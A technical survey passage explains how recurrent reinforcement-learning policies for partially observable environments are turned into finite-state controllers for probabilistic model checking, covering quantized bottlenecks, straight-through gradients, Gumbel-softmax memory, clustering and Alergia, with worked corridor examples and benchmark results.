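# Turning recurrent reinforcement-learning policies into finite-state controllers that can be model-checked with their environments

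## Recurrent policies, partial observation and finite-state controllers

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and reward which actions to take. The rule it learns is its policy. When the agent cannot observe everything that matters about its surroundings, the policy needs memory. Engineers usually provide it with a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of real numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Such policies can perform well, but good performance in training does not guarantee safety. To find out how likely the agent is to enter a dangerous state, an engineer would like to give the policy and a model of the environment to a probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, which computes the probabilities of specified events in a finite model. The hidden state has infinitely many possible values, so the checker cannot handle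 the policy directly. A common remedy is to build a finite-state controller, a machine with finitely many memory values that imitates the network, and check it together with the environment. Building this controller from the network is called extraction.

### Decision processes and observations

A Markov chain consists of a set of states and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent also chooses an action *a* in each state *s*, and T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the next state is *s′*. A reward function may assign a number to each state and action, and the value of a policy is then its expected total reward. Safety questions usually concern a reachability probability, which is the probability that a run ever enters a specified set of states, such as a goal or a trap. Once a policy fixes every choice in an MDP,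 the result is a Markov chain.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation *z* = O(*s*) instead of the state *s* itself, and several states may produce the same observation. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Battleship in which the player learns only whether the last shot hit. The latest observation doesn't include where earlier shots went, so a player who forgets them will fire at the same squares again. Noisy sensors, which return a random observation, also fit this definition if the state space is modestly enlarged.

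A policy for a POMDP maps each history, the sequence of observations and actions so far, to a distribution over actions. A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation.

### The corridor

*Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) tested recurrent networks on a T-maze, and a variant of that maze illustrates these definitions. At the start the agent sees the sign L or the sign R, each with probability 1/2. It then walks forward into a corridor, where it observes "corridor" whichever sign it saw. Each further step keeps it in the corridor with probability 1/2 and takes it to the junction with probability 1/2. The junction also looks the same in both cases. There the agent must turn left if the sign was L and right if it was R. A correct turn leads to the goal and a wrong one to a trap, and neither has an exit. Forward is the only action available before the junction,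 and left and right are the only ones at it.

The model has eight states: a sign state, a corridor state and a junction state for each side, plus the goal and the trap. A memoryless policy can only guess which way to turn at the junction. A policy that remembers the last *k* observations (*k* at least 2) still loses the sign if it has seen "corridor" *k* − 1 times or more, which happens with probability 1/2^(*k*−2). For a window of ten, that is 1 run in 256. A longer window lowers this probability but never brings it to zero. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) define the memory length of a policy as the smallest number of recent steps that determines its action distribution. By that measure, a perfect policy for this corridor has no finite memory length, even though it only needs to store one bit.

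The standard summary of a history is the belief, a probability distribution over the states the agent might be in. After each action, the agent updates its belief by applying the transition probabilities, removing the states that would have produced a different observation, and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The belief keeps all the information in the history that matters for the future, but in many POMDPs the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs, and a policy rarely needs that much detail.

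In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) study how much memory a policy needs. They call two histories compatible if both require the same behavior now and after every continuation that both can reach. In the corridor, "L, corridor" and "L, corridor, corridor" are compatible. "L, corridor" and "R, corridor" are incompatible because, although both require a step forward now, they require different turns if the next observation is "junction". The histories in the corridor therefore fall into two classes, which one bit can distinguish. The policy has to keep that bit even while no action depends on it. In one of their robot tasks, the robot likewise has to remember information before using it. It sees early on which side to grasp an object from and which slot to put it in, then waits. It needs two bits while it waits, although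 waiting uses neither, then one bit after the grasp and none after placement.

### Memory in a recurrent network

A recurrent policy does not store the history. It starts from a fixed hidden state, and at each step combines the current hidden state *h* with the new observation *z*:

*h′* = δ(*h*, *z*)

It then draws an action from a distribution α(*h′*). Training sets the weights inside δ and α. The vector *h* has *d* real entries, where *d* is the width of the recurrent layer.

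In the corridor, a network that has seen L computes one hidden state when it reads the sign and another at each "corridor" observation. To turn correctly, it must keep the vectors that follow L distinct from those that follow R, but neither sequence has to settle down. Forty corridor observations may produce forty different vectors that all lead to a left turn at the junction. Whether the four-hundredth vector does too depends on that network's arithmetic. A finite-state controller replaces all the vectors that follow L with a single memory value.

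Bakker's experiments suggest why people train policies with continuous memory even when one bit is enough. He compared three learners on corridors of fixed length, from 5 to 70 steps, with ten training runs at each length. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose gated cells can hold a value over many steps, succeeded in every run up to length 50 and less often beyond it. An older kind of recurrent network failed at much shorter lengths. A table-based learner did worst, although it had a single memory bit that it could switch on and off, which is exactly the memory the task requires. Bakker attributed this to the lack of a gradient, which left the table-based learner with no direct signal for how an early change to its memory would affect a later reward. Learning algorithms have improved a great deal since, but compact memory is still hard to learn directly. When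 Li and colleagues trained policies whose only memory was a discrete code, none of the 32 runs that had to hold two or three bits over a delay of 100 steps met their standard. People therefore usually train a network with continuous memory first, then either make that memory discrete or add a discretizing layer to the working network.

### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller has a finite set N of memory nodes, an initial node, an action rule and a node-update rule. Either rule can be deterministic or random. In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) write α(*n*, *z*) for the distribution over actions at node *n* on observation *z*, and δ for the node-update rule, which may also depend on the action just taken.

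Two nodes, labelled "left" and "right" in the table, are enough for a perfect policy in the corridor. Either can be the initial node, because observing the sign overwrites it.

| Current node | Observation | Action | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| either | L | forward | left |
| either | R | forward | right |
| left | corridor | forward | left |
| right | corridor | forward | right |
| left | junction | turn left | left |
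| right | junction | turn right | right |

This controller is a Mealy machine because its action depends on both the current node and the current observation. In a Moore machine, the observation first moves the machine to a new node, and that node alone determines the action. A Moore machine for the corridor needs four nodes, two that walk forward (one for each remembered sign) and two that turn. A Mealy machine with *k* nodes and *m* possible observations can be converted into a Moore machine with at most *km* nodes, since each new node can record an old node and the observation just received.

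Amato, Bonet and Zilberstein, in *Finite-State Controllers Based on Mealy Machines for Centralized and Decentralized POMDPs*, pointed out that earlier POMDP controllers had been Moore machines and argued for using Mealy machines instead. Later work often follows them, including *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2022), which searches for controllers without a neural network. Carr and colleagues describe their controllers as an extension of Moore machines, but the action rule reads the observation, which by the usual definition makes them Mealy machines. A recurrent network can be described as either. Its action depends only on the updated hidden state *h′*, as in a Moore machine, but *h′* is a function of the old hidden state and the current observation, so relative to the old hidden state the network is a Mealy machine. The choice matters mainly because it affects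 the number of nodes, and every extra node enlarges the model that the checker has to analyze.

### Estimating a value and computing one

Engineers usually estimate the value of a recurrent policy by simulating it in the environment many times and averaging the results. This works well for typical performance but poorly for rare failures. If a policy enters the trap once in 10,000 runs on average, 1,000 test runs will include no failures about 90 percent of the time. Engineers can instead unroll the network into a feedforward network for a fixed number of steps and analyze that, but the analysis covers only those steps, and Carr and colleagues note that checking every possible input sequence of a given length is intractable.

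A controller avoids the problem because it has finitely many nodes. If the environment also has finitely many states, there are finitely many pairs of state and node, and the expected reward from each pair is a weighted average over the pairs that can follow it. Hansen (1997) built an algorithm for improving POMDP policies on this observation: once the policy is a finite-state controller, evaluating it is straightforward. For a Moore controller the equations, which *Hierarchical POMDP Controller Optimization by Likelihood Maximization* (2012) gives in a slightly more general form, are

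V(*n*, *s*) = Σ_*a* α(*a* | *n*) [ r(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ_*s′*,*n′* T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) δ(*n′* | *n*, O(*s′*)) V(*n′*, *s′*) ]

where r is the reward and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. There is one linear equation for each pair. The two-node Mealy controller for the corridor has a system of the same kind with 16 unknowns, and a large benchmark may have millions, but solving linear systems is routine. Rare failures enter the answer with their exact weight.

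In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) say they extract a controller because they can only estimate the network's value by sampling, while Storm can compute the controller's value. They also treat hidden-model POMDPs, which are finite families of POMDPs with shared states, actions and observations. Any member of the family may be the true environment, so the relevant value is the controller's worst over the family.

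### Why nobody computes the best policy

For an MDP, it is simpler to skip the network and compute an optimal policy from the model, and the best reachability probability can be computed in polynomial time. No algorithm can compute an optimal policy for POMDPs in general when the number of steps is unlimited. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that no algorithm can even approximate the best reachability probability of every POMDP to within 1/3.

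The reason is easiest to see when every state produces the same observation. The agent then learns nothing from its observations, so a deterministic policy is a sequence of actions fixed in advance. Such a POMDP is a probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that reads a string of symbols, flips coins, and accepts the string with some probability. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents three proofs that no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton, whether some string has an acceptance probability above a threshold such as 1/2. In the proof by Anne Condon and Richard Lipton, the string is a purported transcript of a computation on a simple machine with two counters. The automaton cannot store the counters, which may grow without limit, but it can use coin flips to test whether each line of the transcript follows from the one before. Some transcript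 is accepted with probability close to 1 if the machine halts, while every string has an acceptance probability close to 0 if it never does. An algorithm that could tell these cases apart, even roughly, would solve the halting problem. Rote shows that the question stays undecidable even for one fixed automaton with 11 states when only its starting distribution varies.

The result has limits. When rewards are discounted, an algorithm can approximate the best value as closely as desired, because rewards far in the future hardly count. In every POMDP, an algorithm can also approximate the best probability of staying safe forever. Fijalkow and colleagues add that reachability is approximable in POMDPs where the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state. The corridor is one of these POMDPs, since an agent that knows which side the sign indicated never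 loses track of its state. These algorithms may still be far too slow for a model of realistic size.

*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) notes that the quantitative questions remain undecidable even when policies are restricted to finite memory. The blind automaton shows why, because any finite sequence of actions is already a finite-memory policy and there is no bound on how long the sequence must be. Fixing the number of nodes leaves a finite but very long list of deterministic controllers. With 5 nodes, 10 observations and 4 actions, each of the 50 pairs of node and observation has 20 possible combinations of action and next node, which makes about 10^65 controllers.

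Extraction methods therefore use training to find a promising policy and a model checker to evaluate the extracted controller. Carr and colleagues call their version sound but not complete, meaning that any controller the checker confirms does meet the specification in the model, but the search may miss such a controller even if one exists.

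## Quantizing the network's memory with a bottleneck

Carr and colleagues use the extraction method from *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018). Koul and colleagues developed it to understand trained policies, and its use in verification came later. They suspected that the continuous memory of many recurrent policies tracks only a few discrete facts, and that replacing the memory with a short code would expose them. Earlier researchers had extracted finite machines from recurrent networks by dividing the space of hidden states into grid cells or clusters, which produced a machine separate from the network. Koul and colleagues instead put the discrete code inside the network, where ordinary training can still correct it.

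### Encoding, rounding and decoding

The method starts from a finished policy. Koul and colleagues run it in its environment and record two vectors at every step: the hidden state *h* and the observation features *f*, which the network's first layers compute from the raw observation (an image, for instance). They then train one autoencoder on the recorded hidden states and another on the recorded features. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder E that compresses a vector and a decoder D that rebuilds the vector from the compressed version. Here a rounding step sits between the two:

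b(*x*) = D(quantize(E(*x*)))

Each output of E lies between −1 and 1, and quantize rounds it to −1, 0 or +1. The middle layer, which holds these rounded values, is the quantized bottleneck. Koul and colleagues chose three levels because they hoped a unit with a negative, absent or positive influence would be easy to interpret.

A made-up network for the corridor shows what the rounding does. Let it have three hidden units, and let the bottleneck have two units whose inputs are

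*u*₁ = 2*h*₁ − *h*₃ and *u*₂ = *h*₂ + 3*h*₃.

Suppose the hidden state after "L, corridor" is (0.7, −0.4, 0.2). Then *u* = (1.2, 0.2). The encoder's activation function, which the next subsection explains, turns this into (0.75, 0.03), and rounding gives the code (1, 0). Suppose the decoder multiplies the first entry of the code by (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) and the second by (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), then adds the results. It returns (0.8, −0.5, 0.1), which differs from the original hidden state by 0.1 in each entry.

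After one more "corridor", the hidden state might be (0.9, −0.6, 0.0). Its code is also (1, 0), so the decoder returns the same vector as before, the midpoint of the two hidden states. If training minimizes the squared error, the best output for a code is the average of the vectors that share it. After R, a hidden state of (−0.7, 0.4, −0.2) gets the code (−1, 0). The first unit therefore records the sign, and the second is 0 in all three cases.

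### Training through a rounding step

A tanh function would also keep the encoder's outputs between −1 and 1, but its slope near zero is close to 1. A unit whose output should round to 0 would then move away from 0 at the slightest push from training. Koul and colleagues use a function that is flat around zero:

φ(*x*) = 1.5 tanh(*x*) + 0.5 tanh(−3*x*)

At *x* = 0.1, tanh has a slope of 0.99 and φ a slope of 0.11, so with φ it takes many pushes in the same direction to move a unit away from zero. The range of inputs that round to 0 also widens, from about ±0.55 with tanh to about ±0.79 with φ.

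Rounding is a bigger obstacle. Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. A tiny change in a weight that feeds into the rounding step almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the weight stays the same. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator. The network still rounds when computing its output, but the training algorithm calculates gradients as if the rounding step had passed its input through unchanged. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named the method in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* and credited the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton.

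The resulting gradient is biased, meaning that it differs systematically from the true one. For example, suppose a unit has the value 0.4 before rounding, and training tries to bring its rounded value as close as possible to 0.3. The unit rounds to 0, for a squared error of 0.09. The true gradient is zero, but the straight-through gradient is 2 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.6, so training raises the value. Once the value passes 0.5, the unit rounds to 1, the squared error rises to 0.49, and the straight-through gradient becomes +1.4, so training lowers the value again. The unit can keep crossing the threshold for as long as training lasts, even though rounding to 0 always gives the smaller error.

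Bengio and colleagues noted that the estimator is guaranteed to have the right sign for a single layer of neurons, but not once the gradient passes through more layers. In their network for recognizing handwritten digits, where discrete units switched parts of the computation on and off, the straight-through estimator still gave a lower test error than an unbiased estimator, 1.39 percent against 1.89 percent. There is still little theory behind the estimator. Ying (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, notes that the straight-through gradient is generally not a gradient of the network's loss. Ying proves that for one narrow class of two-layer networks, with all first-layer weights starting at zero, the procedure amounts to exact subgradient descent on a different, convex loss, but no such result covers recurrent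 policies.

Koul and colleagues tried putting three-level units into the memory from the start and training the whole policy by reinforcement learning on Atari games. They could not get policies that performed well, even though ordinary recurrent networks learned the same games fairly easily. They don't explain why, but the layer-by-layer problem is a plausible cause. A gradient that links an early observation to a late reward has to pass through the rounding step once for every time step in between, and its sign may become wrong along the way. The autoencoders avoid this because each learns to copy one vector at a time, so the gradient passes through only one rounding step and doesn't depend on a delayed reward. Koul and colleagues found that the autoencoders trained extremely quickly compared with the recurrent network.

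### Putting the autoencoders into the network

Koul and colleagues next insert the two trained autoencoders into the policy. One goes between the features and the recurrent layer. The other goes on the loop that carries the hidden state from one step to the next. In the notation of the previous section, with features in place of the observation, the update becomes

*h′* = δ(b_h(*h*), b_f(*f*))

The two autoencoders don't rebuild every vector perfectly, so the policy can behave differently once they are added. An error in the memory matters more than an error in an ordinary layer, because the network uses the memory to compute the next hidden state.

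Even if the memory autoencoder only added a little noise, its errors could build up over time. Let *d* be the gap between the hidden states of the modified and original networks when both receive the same observations, and let *r* be the reconstruction error at the current step. To a first approximation, the next gap is λ(*d* + *r*), where λ measures how strongly the update passes on a disturbance in the hidden state. With λ = 0.8 and *r* = 0.1 at every step, the gap levels off at 0.4, four times the error of a single step. A cell that holds its value unchanged has λ = 1, so its gap grows by 0.1 at every step if the errors all point the same way.

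Rounding can remove the gap that has built up between the hidden states of the two networks. As long as both states round to the same code, the decoder returns the same vector for both, and only the reconstruction error of a single step remains. If the gap is large enough to push a value across a rounding threshold, the code changes by a whole unit and the modified network continues from a different memory.

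In the corridor, whether the network remembers the sign depends on how the recurrent layer updates the decoded vector (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) when the next observation is "corridor". If the result again has the code (1, 0), it decodes to the same vector, so the code stays the same at every later "corridor", including the four-hundredth. The original network did not guarantee this. If the codes for both signs instead become (0, 0) after one step, the decoder returns the same vector whichever sign the agent saw, and no later observation can restore the distinction. The reconstruction errors in these two cases may be almost equal, so a low average error does not show that the network still remembers the sign.

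When insertion hurts performance, Koul and colleagues fine-tune the modified network to match the original's full probability distribution over actions at each step of the original's recorded runs. They found this much more stable than training it to reproduce only the action the original took. One reason may be that training on the action alone turns a near tie, such as 51 percent against 49 percent, into an all-or-nothing label. Fine-tuning imitates the original policy and ignores reward, so it does not train the network to correct the original's mistakes. It also changes weights, so the fine-tuned network is no longer the one that was originally trained.

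The choice of recorded runs matters too, because an autoencoder is only dependable near the vectors in its training data. Koul and colleagues used deterministic versions of the Atari games, in which a policy that always takes its preferred action repeats the same game every time. For variety, they ran the policy for a random number of steps and then switched to a version that took a random action 30 percent of the time. This made the autoencoders more robust, but they could still fail in rare situations. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board. The modified network didn't press it and let the game time out, which Koul and colleagues traced to poor reconstruction in rare parts of the game.

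### How many codes the network visits

A bottleneck with *B* three-level units has 3^*B* possible codes, so the 64 units of a typical Atari bottleneck allow about 3 × 10^30. A controller with that many memory nodes would be useless, but the policy uses only a small fraction of the possible codes. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, counted the codes that occurred when they ran such networks. On CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a four-unit bottleneck used 7 of its 81 codes and an eight-unit one used 8 of 6,561. On Pong, a 64-unit bottleneck used 384 codes.

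These counts are a poor measure of how much memory a task needs. On Boxing, Danesh and colleagues found 1,274 codes with a 32-unit bottleneck, but the next code never depended on the observation. The policy followed one long chain of codes through a deterministic game. The counts can also miss codes that the network would reach only in unusual runs.

Koul and colleagues turn the visited codes into the states of a Moore machine, fill in its transitions from recorded steps, and merge states that behave alike, as a later section describes. This construction makes the bottleneck testable because, on a task with a known smallest machine, the merged machine should match it.

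### Mode Counter: memory on demand

Koul and colleagues designed a family of environments, called Mode Counter, for this test. The environment is always in one of four hidden modes, and at each step the agent has to name the current mode by choosing one of four actions. Each mode lasts a fixed number of steps. The observation is a number between 0 and 1. At certain steps in each mode, it falls in the quarter of that range that belongs to the mode. At all other steps, it is drawn at random from the whole range and carries no information.

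Three versions require different kinds of memory:

- In Amnesia, every mode lasts one step and every observation is informative, so the agent needs no memory of the past.
- In Blind, no observation is informative, but the modes follow a fixed sequence, so the agent only has to count.
- In Tracker, the next mode is random and only the first observation in each mode is informative. The agent must remember the mode, count the steps until it ends, and then read the next observation.

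The recurrent layer had eight hidden units. Koul and colleagues trained it to imitate the known optimal policy until it matched the training data perfectly. They then tried bottlenecks of four and eight units for both memory and features, giving four combinations per environment.

The paper reports that most cases needed no fine-tuning, but its results table shows a perfect score immediately after the bottlenecks were inserted in only 4 of the 12. Most of the others were within two points of perfect, but Blind with eight units in each bottleneck fell to 78 percent. Blind depends on counting, and no observation can correct a lost count. Fine-tuning brought every case to a perfect score except Tracker with four units in each bottleneck, which stayed at 98 percent.

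That exception arose because the errors from the two four-unit bottlenecks combined to produce wrong actions. When Koul and colleagues inserted either bottleneck alone, the policy remained perfect. Widening either one to eight units also solved the problem after fine-tuning.

The small loss in score went with a large change in the machine. In the 11 perfect cases, the merged machine was exactly the smallest correct one, with 4 states for Amnesia and 10 each for Blind and Tracker. In the 98 percent case it had 50 states. Merging can only remove distinctions that make no difference to behavior, and a network that sometimes goes wrong behaves differently depending on how it got there. (One entry in the table, for Blind, lists 5 states before merging and 10 after. Merging cannot add states, so this must be a misprint.)

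### The Tomita grammars

The second test used seven sets of binary strings known as the Tomita grammars, a standard benchmark for learning finite-state machines. Koul and colleagues treated each as an environment in which the agent reads a string one symbol at a time and must correctly accept or reject it at the end. The recurrent layer had ten hidden units, and the strings were up to 50 symbols long. The observations were already discrete, with only two possible symbols, so they added a bottleneck of 8 or 16 units only to the memory.

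For five of the grammars, the policies kept their perfect accuracy without fine-tuning, and merging produced the known smallest machines, which have between two and five states. Grammars 5 and 6 were harder. Grammar 5 contains the strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four states to track. Grammar 6 contains the strings whose counts of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of three, including zero, which takes three states. The table below compares these two grammars with one of the easy grammars and the Tracker results.

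| Task | Memory units | Codes visited | States after merging | Smallest correct machine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, 4 feature units | 4 | 58 | 50 | 10 | 98% |
| Tracker, 8 feature units | 4 | 23 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Grammar 4 (no "000") | 8 | 17 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Grammar 5 | 8 | 192 | 115 | 4 | 96% |
| Grammar 5 | 16 | 316 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Grammar 6 | 8 | 100 | 12 | 3 | 98% |
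| Grammar 6 | 16 | 518 | 11 | 3 | 99% |

The merged machines match the known ones for every grammar except 6 and, with the smaller bottleneck, 5. Koul and colleagues list only grammar 6 as an exception. The original network was perfect on grammar 5, but inserting an eight-unit bottleneck cut its accuracy to 95 percent, and fine-tuning recovered only one point. The merged machine had 115 states, although four are enough. With a 16-unit bottleneck, the same network gave the exact four-state machine.

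On grammar 6, the original network was only 99 percent accurate even before the bottleneck was added, so a machine that imitated it faithfully could not be the correct three-state one. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) also reports networks that fell short of full accuracy on grammars 5 and 6 and did not yield the correct machines. *Connecting First and Second Order Recurrent Networks with Deterministic Finite Automata* (2019) reports that two common kinds of recurrent network struggled with grammar 6 even with 100 hidden units. In grammars 5 and 6, every symbol changes the state that the machine must be in, so one error makes the count wrong for the rest of the string. In grammar 4, by contrast, a 1 returns the machine to its start state unless "000" has already appeared.

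The accuracy figures are coarse because each grammar's test set had only 100 strings. A match with the known machine is much stronger evidence, because a machine identical to the correct one gives the right answer on strings of every length. Most POMDPs have no known machine to compare with. In those cases, an unexpectedly large machine may be a useful warning, although some tasks need many states.

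### The adaptation for POMDPs

Carr and colleagues simplified the method when they applied it to verification. A POMDP with finitely many observations already has discrete input, as the Tomita grammars do, so they dropped the autoencoder for observation features and kept only the one for memory. This also removes one of the two sources of error that combined in Tracker. Each visited code becomes a memory node, and the network's output layer gives the action probabilities for each node and observation.

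They describe the bottleneck as sitting directly before the output layer. The memory is finite only if the decoded vector is also all that the recurrent layer receives from the previous step. The GRU, the recurrent network Koul and colleagues used, carries only one vector between steps, so a single bottleneck on the loop is enough. Carr and colleagues used an LSTM, which carries a second vector called the cell state. If that vector bypasses the bottleneck, part of the memory is still continuous, and the same code, action and observation can lead to different codes on different occasions. Carr and colleagues mention this possibility and suggest that one could sample each transition repeatedly and make the node-update rule random, but they kept it deterministic because extra memory had brought diminishing returns in their experiments.

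The symbol B_h, which has two meanings in their paper, can also confuse comparisons of their results with other work. In the description of the bottleneck, it is the number of three-level units, so the controller can have up to 3^B_h nodes. In the flowcharts and the plots of results, it is the maximum number of memory nodes. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020), an earlier version of the work, has the same ambiguity. It introduces B_h as a number of neurons that "defines a bound on the number of memory nodes".

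B_h could mean either the maximum number of nodes in the controller or the number of three-level units in the bottleneck. Carr and colleagues set it to 8 for most of their experiments, which allows at most 8 nodes on the first reading and at most 6,561 (3^8) on the second. When a controller fails its check, their procedure may raise B_h by one, which either allows one more node or triples the number of possible codes. The discussion of results fits the first reading better, since it refers to controllers with a single node and to gains that level off between six and eight nodes. But a three-level bottleneck does not by itself limit the controller to a chosen number of nodes, and the paper gives no rule for merging or discarding codes to reach that number.

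## One-hot bottlenecks, clustering and automata learning

A three-level bottleneck with *B* units has 3^*B* codes, so an engineer cannot use it to specify a controller with exactly five memory nodes. In *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024) had to use both two-level and three-level bottlenecks to compare memory limits of 3, 4, 8, 9 and 16. (Carr, Jansen and Topcu co-wrote this paper, which clearly uses B_h for the number of units.) With other extraction methods, the engineer can set the number of nodes or let the data determine it.

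### One unit for each node

Hudák and colleagues criticise three-level bottlenecks because the number of possible nodes grows exponentially with the number of units, the next node can never be chosen at random, and the straight-through estimator gives biased gradients.

Random choices can save nodes. Suppose a policy should wait for about ten steps and then act, while the observation stays the same. A deterministic controller needs ten nodes to count the steps and one more to act afterwards. A randomized controller can use two nodes. If it leaves the first with probability 1/10 at each step, it also waits ten steps on average, though individual waits vary widely.

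As a replacement, Hudák and colleagues propose a self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network (SIG), a second network that learns to imitate the trained policy. It trains on trajectories, which list the observation and action at each step while the policy runs in its environment. The researchers record 4,001 steps in each of 256 parallel simulations, a little over a million observation-action pairs, and do not use the policy's hidden state.

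The memory of a SIG is a vector *m* with one entry for each node. In the finished controller *m* is one-hot, so the entry for the current node is 1 and the others are 0. At each step, a recurrent layer combines *m* with the observation. Some layers use the result to compute a distribution over actions, and an encoder uses it to compute a score *p*_*i* for each node. The next node is drawn at random from the softmax of these scores, which gives node *i* probability e^(*p*_*i*) / Σ_*j* e^(*p*_*j*). Adding one unit to this bottleneck adds one node, so the engineer can choose the maximum number of nodes.

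A random draw blocks gradients much as rounding does. The Gumbel-softmax layer first moves the randomness out of the draw. Let the *g*_*i* be independent random numbers from the standard Gumbel distribution, which a program can generate as −ln(−ln *u*) with *u* uniform between 0 and 1. The node with the largest sum *p*_*i* + *g*_*i* then follows exactly the softmax probabilities. The layer next replaces the choice of the largest sum with a smooth version:

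*y* = softmax((*p* + *g*) / τ)

The positive number τ is the temperature. Suppose three nodes have the scores (2, 1, 0), so their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the noise is (−0.3, 1.2, 0.1). The sums are (1.7, 2.2, 0.1), so a true draw picks the second node. At τ = 1 the layer outputs (0.35, 0.58, 0.07), a blend of three nodes. At τ = 0.1 it outputs (0.007, 0.993, 0.000), which is almost one-hot.

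At a high temperature τ, the gradients are smooth, but the network can store information in the blend, which no finite controller can do. At a low temperature, the output is close to a true draw, but it hardly responds to the scores except near a tie, where it changes sharply. Hudák and colleagues therefore start with a high τ and lower it during training. At any fixed τ, the gradient is exact for the network being trained, unlike the straight-through estimator's. That network still differs from the controller, which uses true draws, and the difference disappears only as τ approaches zero.

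Training raises the probability that the SIG assigns to the recorded actions. These actions are sampled from the policy's distribution, so actions to which the policy gives nearly equal probability appear about equally often in the data. Hudák and colleagues make the SIG larger than the policy network so that it can express as much of the policy as possible without memory. They also apply dropout, which switches off random units during training, to discourage the SIG from using more memory than it needs.

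To turn the trained SIG into a controller, they go through every pair of a node *n* and an observation *z*:

1. Set *m* to the one-hot vector for *n*.
2. Feed *m* and *z* through the recurrent layer to get an action distribution and a hidden state.
3. Feed that hidden state through the encoder to get a distribution over the next node.
4. Enter both distributions in the controller's tables.

They then drop the nodes that the controller can't reach from its start. For three nodes and a benchmark with 158,000 observations, the procedure takes 474,000 passes through the network. The tables capture the SIG completely, apart from the switch to true draws, because the recurrent layer receives only *m* from the previous step. This avoids a problem with the bottleneck that Carr and colleagues used, which the LSTM's cell state could bypass.

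The recorded policy differs slightly from the trained one. The benchmarks usually forbid some actions in some states, and during training the simulator replaced forbidden choices with random permitted ones. For the recordings, Hudák and colleagues instead removed the forbidden actions from the policy's distribution. This slightly affected performance but made extraction more stable.

They also tried training a SIG directly by reinforcement learning. Its discrete memory hampered exploration, and it learned much more slowly than an ordinary recurrent network. Koul and colleagues had encountered similar problems with three-level units.

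### Clustering the hidden states

*Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original network and clusters its hidden states. It considers POMDPs in which each transition probability is known only to lie in some interval, and the networks learn by imitating an approximate planner.

They compare three ways to discretize the memory. The bottleneck of Koul and colleagues and k-means++, a standard clustering algorithm, both start after the network has been trained. The third, which they call a QRNN, builds the bottleneck into the network and trains both together on the imitation task. Their main results use k-means++ with at most nine clusters.

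K-means++ clusters the hidden states that the network computes on its training histories, which come from 256 simulations of up to 200 steps. Each hidden state has 16 entries. The algorithm picks *k* hidden states as starting centres, favouring those far from the centres it already has. It then alternates between assigning every hidden state to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its group. Each group becomes a memory node, and its centre stands in for all of its members. In the made-up corridor network, with two clusters, one for each sign, L's centre would be the same vector that the bottleneck's decoder returned.

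Galesloot and colleagues build the controller by feeding each centre, together with each possible observation, through the network's update. The output layer turns the new hidden state into an action distribution, and the group containing that state is the next node, so the node update is deterministic.

Clustering depends on distances between hidden states, and these distances may have little to do with behavior. Suppose one unit of a corridor network drifts from −0.9 to 0.9 over time, while the unit that stores the sign (L or R) is always 0.1 or −0.1. Two clusters will separate early steps from late ones, and both will mix L with R. A bottleneck that learns to reconstruct hidden states has the same weakness. The QRNN should be less prone to it, because its training penalizes wrong actions instead of poor reconstructions.

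The experiments partly support this. In the 2024 version, the QRNN failed to train on two of the four benchmarks. On the other two, it produced better controllers than a bottleneck added afterwards when both imitated the same planner, but k-means++ did better than either. Galesloot and colleagues attribute the failures to instability from updating the bottleneck with the gradients of the whole network.

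The 2024 version also reports that the reconstruction error of a bottleneck added afterwards rose as the network's own imitation error fell. It suggests that this happens because the network spreads its hidden states over more of the available space as training goes on. If so, a policy may become harder to discretize as it improves, and a bottleneck that worked well early in training may not work well at the end.

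### Merging histories with Alergia

Extraction can also start from the trajectories alone and use counting instead of a second network. Researchers were already extracting finite-state machines from recurrent networks in the 1990s, and some later methods learn the machine by querying the network. Hudák and colleagues instead use Alergia, a 1994 algorithm that learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories.

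*Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) extended Alergia to systems that receive inputs and produce outputs, so that engineers could learn and check models of such systems. Hudák and colleagues treat the policy as the system, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs.

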